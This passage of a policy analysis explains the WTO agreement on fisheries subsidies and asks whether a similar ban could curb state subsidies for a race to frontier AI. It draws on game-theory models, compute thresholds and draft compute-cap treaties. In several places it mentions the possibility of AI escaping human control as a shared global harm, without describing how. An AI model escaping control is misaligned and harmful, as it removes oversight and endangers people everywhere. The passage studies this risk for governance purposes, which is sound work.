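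Who decides whether the stock is overfished depends on where the trawlers fish. Norland decides within 200 nautical miles of its coast, even though it also pays the subsidy. Westmark decides in its own waters, and the regional body decides on the high seas. The stock is 100,000 tonnes below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, but this has no legal effect until the responsible authority recognises the stock as overfished. Norland has no duty to assess its own stocks, and if it never does, it only has to take special care when subsidising fishing for them.

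If Norland's fisheries agency does recognise the problem, the government must stop the payments or use the rebuilding exception. It could, for example, limit the catch to 90,000 tonnes a year. At its present size the stock grows by 96,000 tonnes a year, so it would recover to 500,000 tonnes in about twelve years if the fleet kept to the limit. Norland could keep paying for fuel during the recovery. Irschlinger and Tipping point out that the treaty does not explicitly require evidence that rebuilding measures work. If the trawlers landed 100,000 tonnes a year, the stock would keep shrinking and Norland could still invoke the exception. However, a panel might doubt that a government had "implemented" a limit it did not enforce.

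If Norland has no rebuilding measures, Westmark can bring a WTO case. But if Norland is a developing country fishing in its own waters, Westmark must wait until 15 September 2027, when the two-year protection ends.

### Harm to a stock instead of harm to trade

Westmark would have to prove that Norland pays the subsidy, that the responsible authority has recognised the stock as overfished, and that the subsidised trawlers fish it. It would not have to prove that its own companies lost sales or that the subsidy caused the stock to decline. The treaty therefore avoids the question of what would have happened without the subsidy, which made the Airbus and Boeing disputes so long.

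The fisheries agreement takes most of its legal framework from the SCM Agreement, including the definition of a subsidy, the test of specificity, and the fast procedure for prohibited subsidies, under which a government that loses the dispute must withdraw the subsidy. As in other WTO disputes, Norland could block the ruling by appealing it.

Countries cannot impose countervailing duties to enforce the fisheries bans. Even if they could, a duty on Norland's fish would not help the fish stock if Norland sold the fish elsewhere. Westmark keeps its rights under the SCM Agreement, so it could still impose a duty if subsidised imports injured its own fishing industry.

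Panels are not allowed to make findings that depend on a territorial claim. If Norland and Westmark both claim the waters where the trawlers work, a panel may be unable to decide which of them was entitled to declare the stock overfished, and the complaint could fail as a result.

### What the bans leave out

The agreement's biggest omission is support for fleet capacity. Norland can pay for fifty new trawlers as long as they fish legally, in managed waters, for stocks that no authority has recognised as overfished. An official quoted by the Third World Network describes subsidies for fuel, shipbuilding and operating losses as the main causes of overcapacity and depletion. When the ban on subsidies for fishing overfished stocks takes effect, a government may already have paid for the boats that depleted them.

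A draft often called Fish 2 would fill this gap. Tipping and Irschlinger (2026), in *Examining Key Steps in “Fish 2” negotiations*, describe the latest version, from November 2024. It would ban subsidies that contribute to overcapacity or overfishing and would presume that eight types do so, including support for vessels, fuel, wages and operating losses. A government could still pay them if it showed that it had measures to keep stocks at a sustainable level. Rich countries and the ten largest subsidisers would have to show this sooner and in more detail than others. Small-scale fishing in developing countries would be exempt, as would developing countries with less than 0.8 percent of the world catch. Negotiators have also considered a cap on each member's total spending and a general ban with a list of permitted subsidies.

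The existing bans also depend on decisions by authorities that may not want to make them. A coastal state that declares a stock overfished puts its own subsidies at risk, so it has a reason to delay the assessment. Serdy (2023), in *The 2022 Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, warns that the ban on subsidies for illegal fishing could indirectly damage fisheries management. For example, governments could resist blacklisting a vessel because its owner would now lose subsidies as well as fishing rights.

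Under Article 12, the agreement ends after four years, on 15 September 2029, unless members adopt "comprehensive disciplines" or the General Council, in which all members sit, decides otherwise. Irschlinger and Tipping say negotiators included this clause to make the promise of further talks credible. But it puts pressure only on governments that value the three existing bans. A government that would like the bans to end can wait, and may also be able to block an extension, because the General Council normally acts by consensus.

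### The position at the end of 2026

The agreement binds only members that have accepted it. Forty-two have not, and they account for almost 20 percent of the world's sea catch, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026). They include Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation. India accepted the agreement on 20 July, according to IANS's *Experts deliberate on WTO fisheries subsidies pact, implementation challenges* (2026).

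A new Committee on Fisheries Subsidies oversees the agreement and held its first regular meeting in May. At its second, on 29 October, it reviewed 34 notifications and adopted its first annual report, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). By then 28 members had filed 78 notifications, although 124 had accepted the agreement. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks because the EU can file for its 27 states. Members had until mid-September to report how they were implementing the bans, but the committee reviewed reports from only Albania, Costa Rica and Switzerland. Eleven members, including China, submitted lists of vessels or operators they had found fishing illegally. A fund for poorer members has approved 43 grants worth about $5.1 million to help them comply. No member appears to have brought a dispute under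 the agreement yet.

Negotiators are still exchanging ideas on the broader ban. In March, ministers asked for recommendations in time for their next conference, which is likely to be in 2028. The chair scheduled three "Fish Weeks" for the autumn to prepare for negotiations in 2027, and expects much of that year's work to concern fleets that fish far from home.

The United States, India and Indonesia oppose the current draft. The United States has rejected it as a basis for further work without publicly explaining why. Indonesia argues that the draft infringes a state's right under the law of the sea to manage its own waters.

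India objects to the exemption for sustainable stocks because rich countries can afford the surveys needed to qualify and could keep subsidising as before. It proposes basing exemptions on subsidies per fisher instead, which it puts at $35 a year in India and up to $79,000 in some developed countries. The exemption does favour governments with good data, but subsidies per fisher are a poor measure of damage to stocks, because thousands of lightly subsidised boats can exhaust a stock as thoroughly as a few expensive trawlers.

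## Could a similar ban limit subsidies for an AI race?

The fisheries agreement bans some subsidies because they damage a shared resource, even if no country loses trade. Governments could try the same approach with racing subsidies, meaning public support that speeds up or expands the development of the most capable AI systems (frontier AI) in rivalry with other states. No government appears to have proposed this. The closest proposals are researchers' draft treaties that would limit how much computing power developers may use to train AI models.

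### AI risk as a shared harm

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China. One country could overtake the other, fear of falling behind could lead to war, and humanity could lose control of the AI. Loss of control most resembles overfishing. The winner would get most of the military and commercial advantage, but if its AI escaped control, people everywhere would suffer, including those in countries that never joined the race. Each government therefore has a reason to spend more on speed and less on caution than would be best for all of them.

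A subsidy can make this worse by provoking a rival to subsidise too. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, such a programme could start the race that its supporters want the US to win.

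The size of the risk is disputed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Concern is therefore common among specialists, but the survey does not measure the risk or how much of it comes from subsidies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in any country's interest, partly because the winner may not be able to dominate the losers. If governments accepted this argument, they would have much less need for a ban. A ban matters most if each government believes it would gain by racing while others hold back.

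### Would two countries keep to a ban?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models this choice for two countries. Suppose that Norland and Westmark each decide whether to subsidise a faster route to AGI. The first to reach AGI gains 100 units of value and the other gains 20. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one subsidises, its chance rises to 75 percent. If at least one country subsidises, the additional risk lowers each country's result by 10 units. The table shows the expected result for Norland, then Westmark.

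| | Westmark does not subsidise | Westmark subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| Norland does not subsidise | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Norland subsidises | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Norland does better by subsidising whatever Westmark does, and the same is true for Westmark. Both therefore subsidise and end up with 50 each, although they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

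Here *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, *x* is the chance that a country without a subsidy still beats one with a subsidy, and *c* is the shared cost. In the example, the left side is 20 and *c* is 10.

If the shared cost rises to 30, a country that subsidises alone gets only 50, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But each would still subsidise if it expected the other to. The problem is then a lack of trust, which a treaty with good inspections could solve. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise rejects the common argument that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does.

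In this model, one country racing is enough to cause all of the shared harm, so a ban that left out either the United States or China would achieve nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the risk might be greater if both countries accelerated. They assume that a country speeds up by neglecting safety, but a subsidised developer does not have to do that.

Agreement becomes harder as AGI gets closer. In a version of the model with repeated rounds, two countries can keep to the slower pace if:

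[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

*p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* is what each country earns in the meantime if both go slowly, and *F* is what a country earns by speeding up alone. With the numbers in the table and a *p* of 90 percent, *C* has to exceed *F* by about 1.1 units per round. If *p* falls to 50 percent, *C* has to exceed *F* by 10 units. Trade retaliation could help by lowering *F*, but it would have to be large. If one unit is worth $10 billion, the two gaps are about $11 billion and $100 billion a round. The arbitrators in the Airbus case let the United States retaliate against $7.5 billion of trade a year.

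Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a pause served a country's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They measure the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. A country keeps to a mutual pause if this cost is at least:

[*W* ÷ 0.15] × (1 − e^−*b*) × *P* − 1

It pauses even if its rival races when the cost is at least:

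[0.85 × *W* ÷ 0.15] × (e^*b* − 1) × *P* − 1

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. *P* is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. The speed gained by racing, *b*, is 0.15 divided by a measure of technological uncertainty, *σ*. The table gives the results for two equally capable countries.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Cost at which a mutual pause holds | Cost at which a country pauses alone |
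|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

An agreement is useful only if the harm from a catastrophe falls between the two values in each row. If the harm is lower, the countries would break the agreement, and if it is higher, they would pause without one. In the first row, the agreement holds only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If Norland is ahead and would win 73 percent of races at equal effort, its threshold falls to 0.4, but Westmark's rises to 2.8. The country that is behind is therefore harder to keep in the agreement.

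Roussel and colleagues argue that experts, the public and governments increasingly see a loss of control as costly, so a pause may be closer to serving countries' own interests than critics assume. They accept that competition still dominates. Their evidence of growing concern includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. They also model a complete pause, whereas a ban on subsidies would leave companies free to keep racing with their own money.

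### A one-sentence ban

Suppose that WTO members adopted this rule, applying the SCM Agreement's definition of a subsidy to services as well as goods:

> No member shall grant or maintain a subsidy for training AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or for chips, data centres or computing time used mainly for such training.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that speed in practice, 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in 29 days. The EU plans about that many processors for each AI gigafactory.

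| Support | Does the ban apply? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion grant for a chip factory | Probably not | Nobody knows in advance who will use the chips |
| University voucher for 64 processors for 30 days | No | A public laboratory could not train a very large model for medicine or climate science |
| Sales tax exemption for data centres | Only for sites used mainly for frontier training | Operators can mix training with other work |
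| $5 billion state purchase of new shares in a frontier laboratory | Not if the price is fair | The laboratory can spend all the money on training |

Whether the ban covers the factory grant depends on the word "mainly". If 30 percent of a factory's output is AI processors, and a quarter of those train frontier models, only 7.5 percent of its output contributes to the race, so the ban does not apply. Replacing "mainly" with "partly" would extend the ban to almost every advanced chip factory, including those that mostly supply phones and cars.

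The university voucher is easy to exclude. If the processors are H100s, 64 of them do about 7 × 10²² operations in 30 days, roughly 1/1,500 of the threshold. A data centre is harder to classify. If its owner uses 45 percent of the servers for frontier training and the rest to answer customers' questions, the sales tax exemption is legal. But the owner could change that split within hours, so inspectors would need continuous records of what the chips were doing.

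A deeper problem with using the SCM Agreement's definition is that it depends on whether support is offered on better terms than the market's, which has little to do with whether the support makes AI more dangerous. If Norland buys the shares at the same price as private investors, the laboratory receives no benefit, so there is no subsidy. Yet the laboratory has $5 billion more to spend, and a cautious private investor might have refused to provide that much. The ban could instead cover all public financing of frontier training, whatever the terms, but it would then also prohibit a market-rate loan with strict safety conditions.

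Government contracts and government laboratories could be even bigger gaps. The SCM Agreement's list of financial contributions includes government purchases of goods but does not mention purchases of services, so Norland could pay the laboratory generously for access to its models. Norland could also train the models in a laboratory run by one of its ministries. That would not subsidise anyone, so a government-run Manhattan Project for AI would probably be lawful under the ban. A strict subsidy rule could therefore move development from companies into secret military programmes.

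### Where AI differs from fish

| Element | Fisheries agreement | Ban on racing subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | A fish stock | Safety from accidents and loss of control |
| Threshold | Official recognition that a stock is overfished | A limit on computing, or a test for dangerous abilities |
| Who decides | Coastal states and regional fisheries bodies | No existing body |
| What outsiders can see | Ships, ports and landed fish | Large data centres, but not what the chips are doing |
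| Possible exceptions | Rebuilding a stock, disaster relief, temporary protection for developing countries | Safety research, countries with little AI computing |
| Security concerns | Rarely important | A main motive for the subsidies |

Scientists can estimate how many tonnes of fish a stock replaces each year, but nobody can calculate a safe yearly amount of AI progress. A limit on computing is only a rough substitute, because better methods can reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If they halve it each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the threshold. A test for dangerous abilities would be closer to the concern, but Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI as imprecise and often wrong. An overfished stock can recover if fleets catch less, whereas a loss of control over AI might be permanent,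 so the ban would have to apply before anyone had proof of harm.

The fisheries agreement also relies on existing bodies. In 2024 several governments, but not China, agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, which could test models and report to the WTO. National institutes would face the same conflict of interest as a coastal state that assesses its own fish stocks, because an American institute's finding that an American model was dangerous would stop American subsidies.

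An exception for safety research would be hard to limit because the same work often makes AI more useful. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents and also makes the model easier to sell. An exception for countries with little AI computing would mostly cover countries far from the frontier, but a large laboratory could put its subsidised data centre in one of them, much as shipowners register vessels abroad to avoid strict rules. The exception would therefore have to depend on who controls the computing as well as where it is.

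The security exception is probably the most serious legal obstacle. Governments want to lead in AI partly for military reasons, so they would invoke the exception to defend the subsidies the ban is meant to stop. Naidu warns that the United States wants each country to decide for itself when the exception applies. A ban could state that the exception does not apply, but a government that considers AI vital to its defence would be unlikely to sign it.

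### How much would a ban slow development?

Private companies pay for most frontier AI, which may be the strongest practical objection to a ban. Suppose public support covers 5 percent of a developer's computing and the developer would replace half of it with private money. A ban would then reduce its computing by 2.5 percent. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, that would delay a model of a given size by about a week. A 20 percent reduction would delay it by only about two months.

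A ban would have more effect where private capital is scarce or the state provides much of the investment. That could make it one-sided, because American companies can raise more private money than most of their foreign competitors. China would have a reason to refuse a rule that limits state funding but not private investment. The imbalance may be smaller than it looks, since Chinese companies have money of their own. Roussel and colleagues note that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

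The ban could become much more important if private investment collapsed. Hynix survived because its creditors rescued it, and the countries that imposed duties said the South Korean government had pressured those creditors. A government could arrange a similar rescue for a failing AI laboratory, and by then frontier training might not continue without public money. Negotiating a rule on rescues before a crisis would be easier than asking a government to let a national champion fail during one.

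Another objection is that subsidies can make AI safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing between performance and safety. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are:

*s* = *a* × *X*_s^*α* × *p*^−*θ*

*X*_s is the computing spent on safety, *p* is the model's performance, and *a* and *α* describe how productive safety work is. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Performance depends on the rest of the computing, raised to the power *β*. If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*).

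Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. If *θ* is 1.5, doubling its computing lowers that chance to about 88 percent. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling its computing raises it to about 91 percent. Cheaper computing is therefore harmful only if performance makes safety much harder. Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier AI.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a sufficiently large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one can be careful without falling behind. This result depends on the funder acting for everyone's safety. If Norland gave its own laboratory an overwhelming advantage, Westmark would see this as an attempt to win the race and might respond with a subsidy of its own. A smaller subsidy to one developer can make a disaster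 more likely, because it intensifies the race without ending it.

Chips have many uses besides AI, and Goldberg and colleagues found that support for semiconductor production can spread knowledge abroad. These benefits are a good reason to leave chip factories out of the ban. In frontier AI, however, spreading knowledge can do harm as well as good. Sharing a safety technique helps everyone, but sharing a training method can narrow the gap between rivals, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues the temptation to race is greatest when rivals are nearly equal.

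### Trade models in which subsidy races pay

Economists have found conditions under which countries gain from competing with subsidies. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) simulates six large economies and the rest of the world, with 44 industries. Each government chooses the policies that maximise its own country's real income, taking the others' choices as given. The table shows the resulting changes in real income.

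| | All subsidise | Only the US and China subsidise | All fight a tariff war without subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +1.31% | +1.28% | −1.01% |
| China | +2.42% | +3.31% | −2.56% |
| EU | +1.03% | −0.51% | −1.80% |
| Japan | +1.14% | −0.61% | −2.21% |
| India | +2.56% | −0.50% | −1.84% |

Countries gain because production in some industries becomes cheaper as they grow, and companies ignore this effect when they decide how much to produce. The effect is strongest in computers and electronics, where doubling the workforce lowers the cost of each unit by about 32 percent if wages and input prices stay the same, compared with about 9 percent in cars. The results give Europe and Japan reasons both to object to a subsidy race between the United States and China and to join it.

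The gains require governments to choose the right subsidies. When Wang and colleagues let China's rates vary at random between 10 and 190 percent of their best level, China usually gained little and often lost. Real governments know less than the simulated ones and face more lobbying, so the figures in the table are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

*Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) studies products that become more valuable as more people use them. Hashimzade and Sun find that research subsidies can benefit both countries if this network effect is strong and the two countries' products either differ enough or work well together. If the products are close substitutes, each government mainly helps its company take customers from the other, and the two countries lose overall. Rival frontier models are probably close substitutes for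 many users, although chips from one country and software from another can complement each other. Hashimzade and Sun also find that one country's research subsidy encourages the other to subsidise, which fits the idea of a race.

Neither model includes the risk of accidents, war or loss of control, and a small increase in that risk could outweigh the gains. The 1.31 percent gain for the United States would disappear if the race raised the chance of permanently losing all income by about 1.3 percentage points, or the chance of permanently losing half by about 2.6 points. The gain comes from subsidies across many industries, so the part due to AI would be smaller and a lower risk would cancel it. Supporters of a ban would still have to show that subsidies raise the risk by that much.

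### What the WTO reform talks allow

New limits on subsidies are already on the WTO's agenda, but its largest members want different things. *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (Spisak, 2026) reports that the number of new subsidy measures a year more than tripled over the past decade. *WTO Reform* (Naidu, 2026) compares the main reform papers that members had submitted by February.

The EU is the most likely supporter of stricter rules. The *EU Submission on WTO Reform* lists industrial policy among the challenges that a reformed WTO should address. The EU wants new limits on heavy subsidies, state-owned companies and support that props up failing companies. It also proposes better treatment for subsidies that governments report. This would be a useful first step for AI because so little is public about support for computing. Yet the EU plans its own gigafactories and would be very unlikely to accept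 a ban that stopped them while American companies built larger ones with private money.

The United States also objects to other countries' subsidies but doubts that the WTO can deal with them. In a December 2025 paper, it said the WTO cannot solve overcapacity or economic security problems. The United States prefers agreements whose benefits go only to the countries that join, and it considers the rule of equal treatment for all members unsuited to the present era. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *14th WTO Ministerial Conference* notes that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the WTO "not a serious forum" after the March 2026 ministerial conference.

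China's position is less clear, and none of the papers in Naidu's comparison is Chinese. At the conference, China warned that imposing external criteria would marginalise the most vulnerable members. It had already told the WTO's subsidies committee that overcapacity was outside the committee's remit. China might accept a narrow rule on the largest training runs more easily than one on chip factories, because it needs those factories to reduce its dependence on foreign chips.

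The African Group wants more freedom to support industry, including through local content rules. Its proposal to restore the safe harbour for research subsidies could conflict with a ban, because the safe harbour could protect some subsidies for an AI race unless members excluded frontier AI from it.

The March conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, showed how far members were from any such agreement. *MC14 ends with no outcomes on key issues; IFDA bid blocked* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the conference ended without a declaration on WTO reform. Several anonymous participants blamed the United States for linking other subjects to its demand for a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The failed draft contained no new subsidy rule and would only have committed members to continue talks on a "level playing field", the WTO's term for subsidies and other state intervention, and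 to prepare recommendations for the next conference.

The chair of the WTO conference recommended that the work continue, and the Third World Network reports that members were ready to resume talks in four areas, including the level playing field. But the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) notes that the talks lack the political mandate a declaration would have given them. Any new rule also needs consensus, so a single member can block it.

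The fisheries talks took 21 years to produce three narrow bans. AI negotiations that began now and took as long would end in 2047. Experts surveyed in 2023 saw an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by that year, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have since moved much earlier. A ban would also need a way to enforce rulings. Brazil has suggested that members begin by promising not to appeal to the WTO's empty Appellate Body, but members have not agreed.

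### A pact among chip powers

A smaller group could move faster. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Korea and Taiwan control most of the machines, factories and memory needed for advanced AI chips, and they could agree not to outbid each other with subsidies for frontier training. The SCM Agreement already accommodates one pact among a smaller group by exempting export credits that follow interest-rate terms agreed among mostly rich countries.

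Without China, however, such a pact could look like an alliance to win the race. The online publication Bot Populi already sees signs of division in two rival groups, the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle-sized AI powers build frontier models together. A joint programme could replace several national ones, but it could also add another competitor to the race.

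### Safety conditions on public money

Governments can attach safety conditions to subsidies without waiting for a treaty. Norland could require a laboratory to accept outside testing, report accidents and repay the money if it breaks the rules. The SCM Agreement does not prevent this, because such conditions do not require the laboratory to export or to use domestic goods.

Subsidies are hard to restrict to one purpose. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on safety and receives another $1 billion for safety research. It can spend the subsidy as promised and move its own $1 billion to faster training. To prevent this, Norland would have to require $2 billion of total safety spending and check the accounts. Jensen and colleagues describe a similar problem with computing, which a developer can use for either safety research or faster training.

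Conditions also last only as long as a government wants to enforce them. The US government gave up its right to reclaim Intel's earlier grants when it bought shares in the company. A government that believed it was losing an AI race would face even more pressure to waive its conditions. Conditions would still be worth having, because a government can adopt them now and learn which ones work.

### Limits on computing outside the WTO

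A treaty on computing would address the risk more directly, because it would apply to private companies and military laboratories as well as subsidised ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, is more detailed. It suggests monitoring training runs above 10²² operations and prohibiting those above 10²⁴.

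This cap is very strict. It is a hundredth of the threshold in the one-sentence ban. About 1,000 H100 chips could reach it in 29 days, at a cost of about $1.7 million if each chip rents for $2.50 an hour. The largest companies passed the cap years ago, and governments would have to stop work already under way, not just slow its growth.

Inspectors would have some advantages over those enforcing a subsidy ban. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them, so governments could track where they go. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to check that both sides comply. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, argues that countries can avoid a race if they can verify that their rivals are not pursuing superintelligence. Verification is also valuable in the model by Abraham and colleagues, because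 each country speeds up if it expects the other to.

A treaty also needs a way to end or relax its limits. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear which conditions should trigger this. If the conditions are too easy to meet, the limits may end before AI is safe, and if they are impossible to meet, governments may refuse to join. Political support is the larger problem for now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that MIRI's proposal, published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

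If governments did agree on such limits, a subsidy ban could help enforce them. Under the fisheries agreement, members must stop subsidizing a vessel after a responsible authority finds that it fished illegally. An AI treaty could similarly require members to stop all public support, including tax relief and share purchases, for any developer that exceeded the computing limit. Inspectors would then have to establish only that the developer broke the limit, not whether a chip factory or tax break had contributed to a race.
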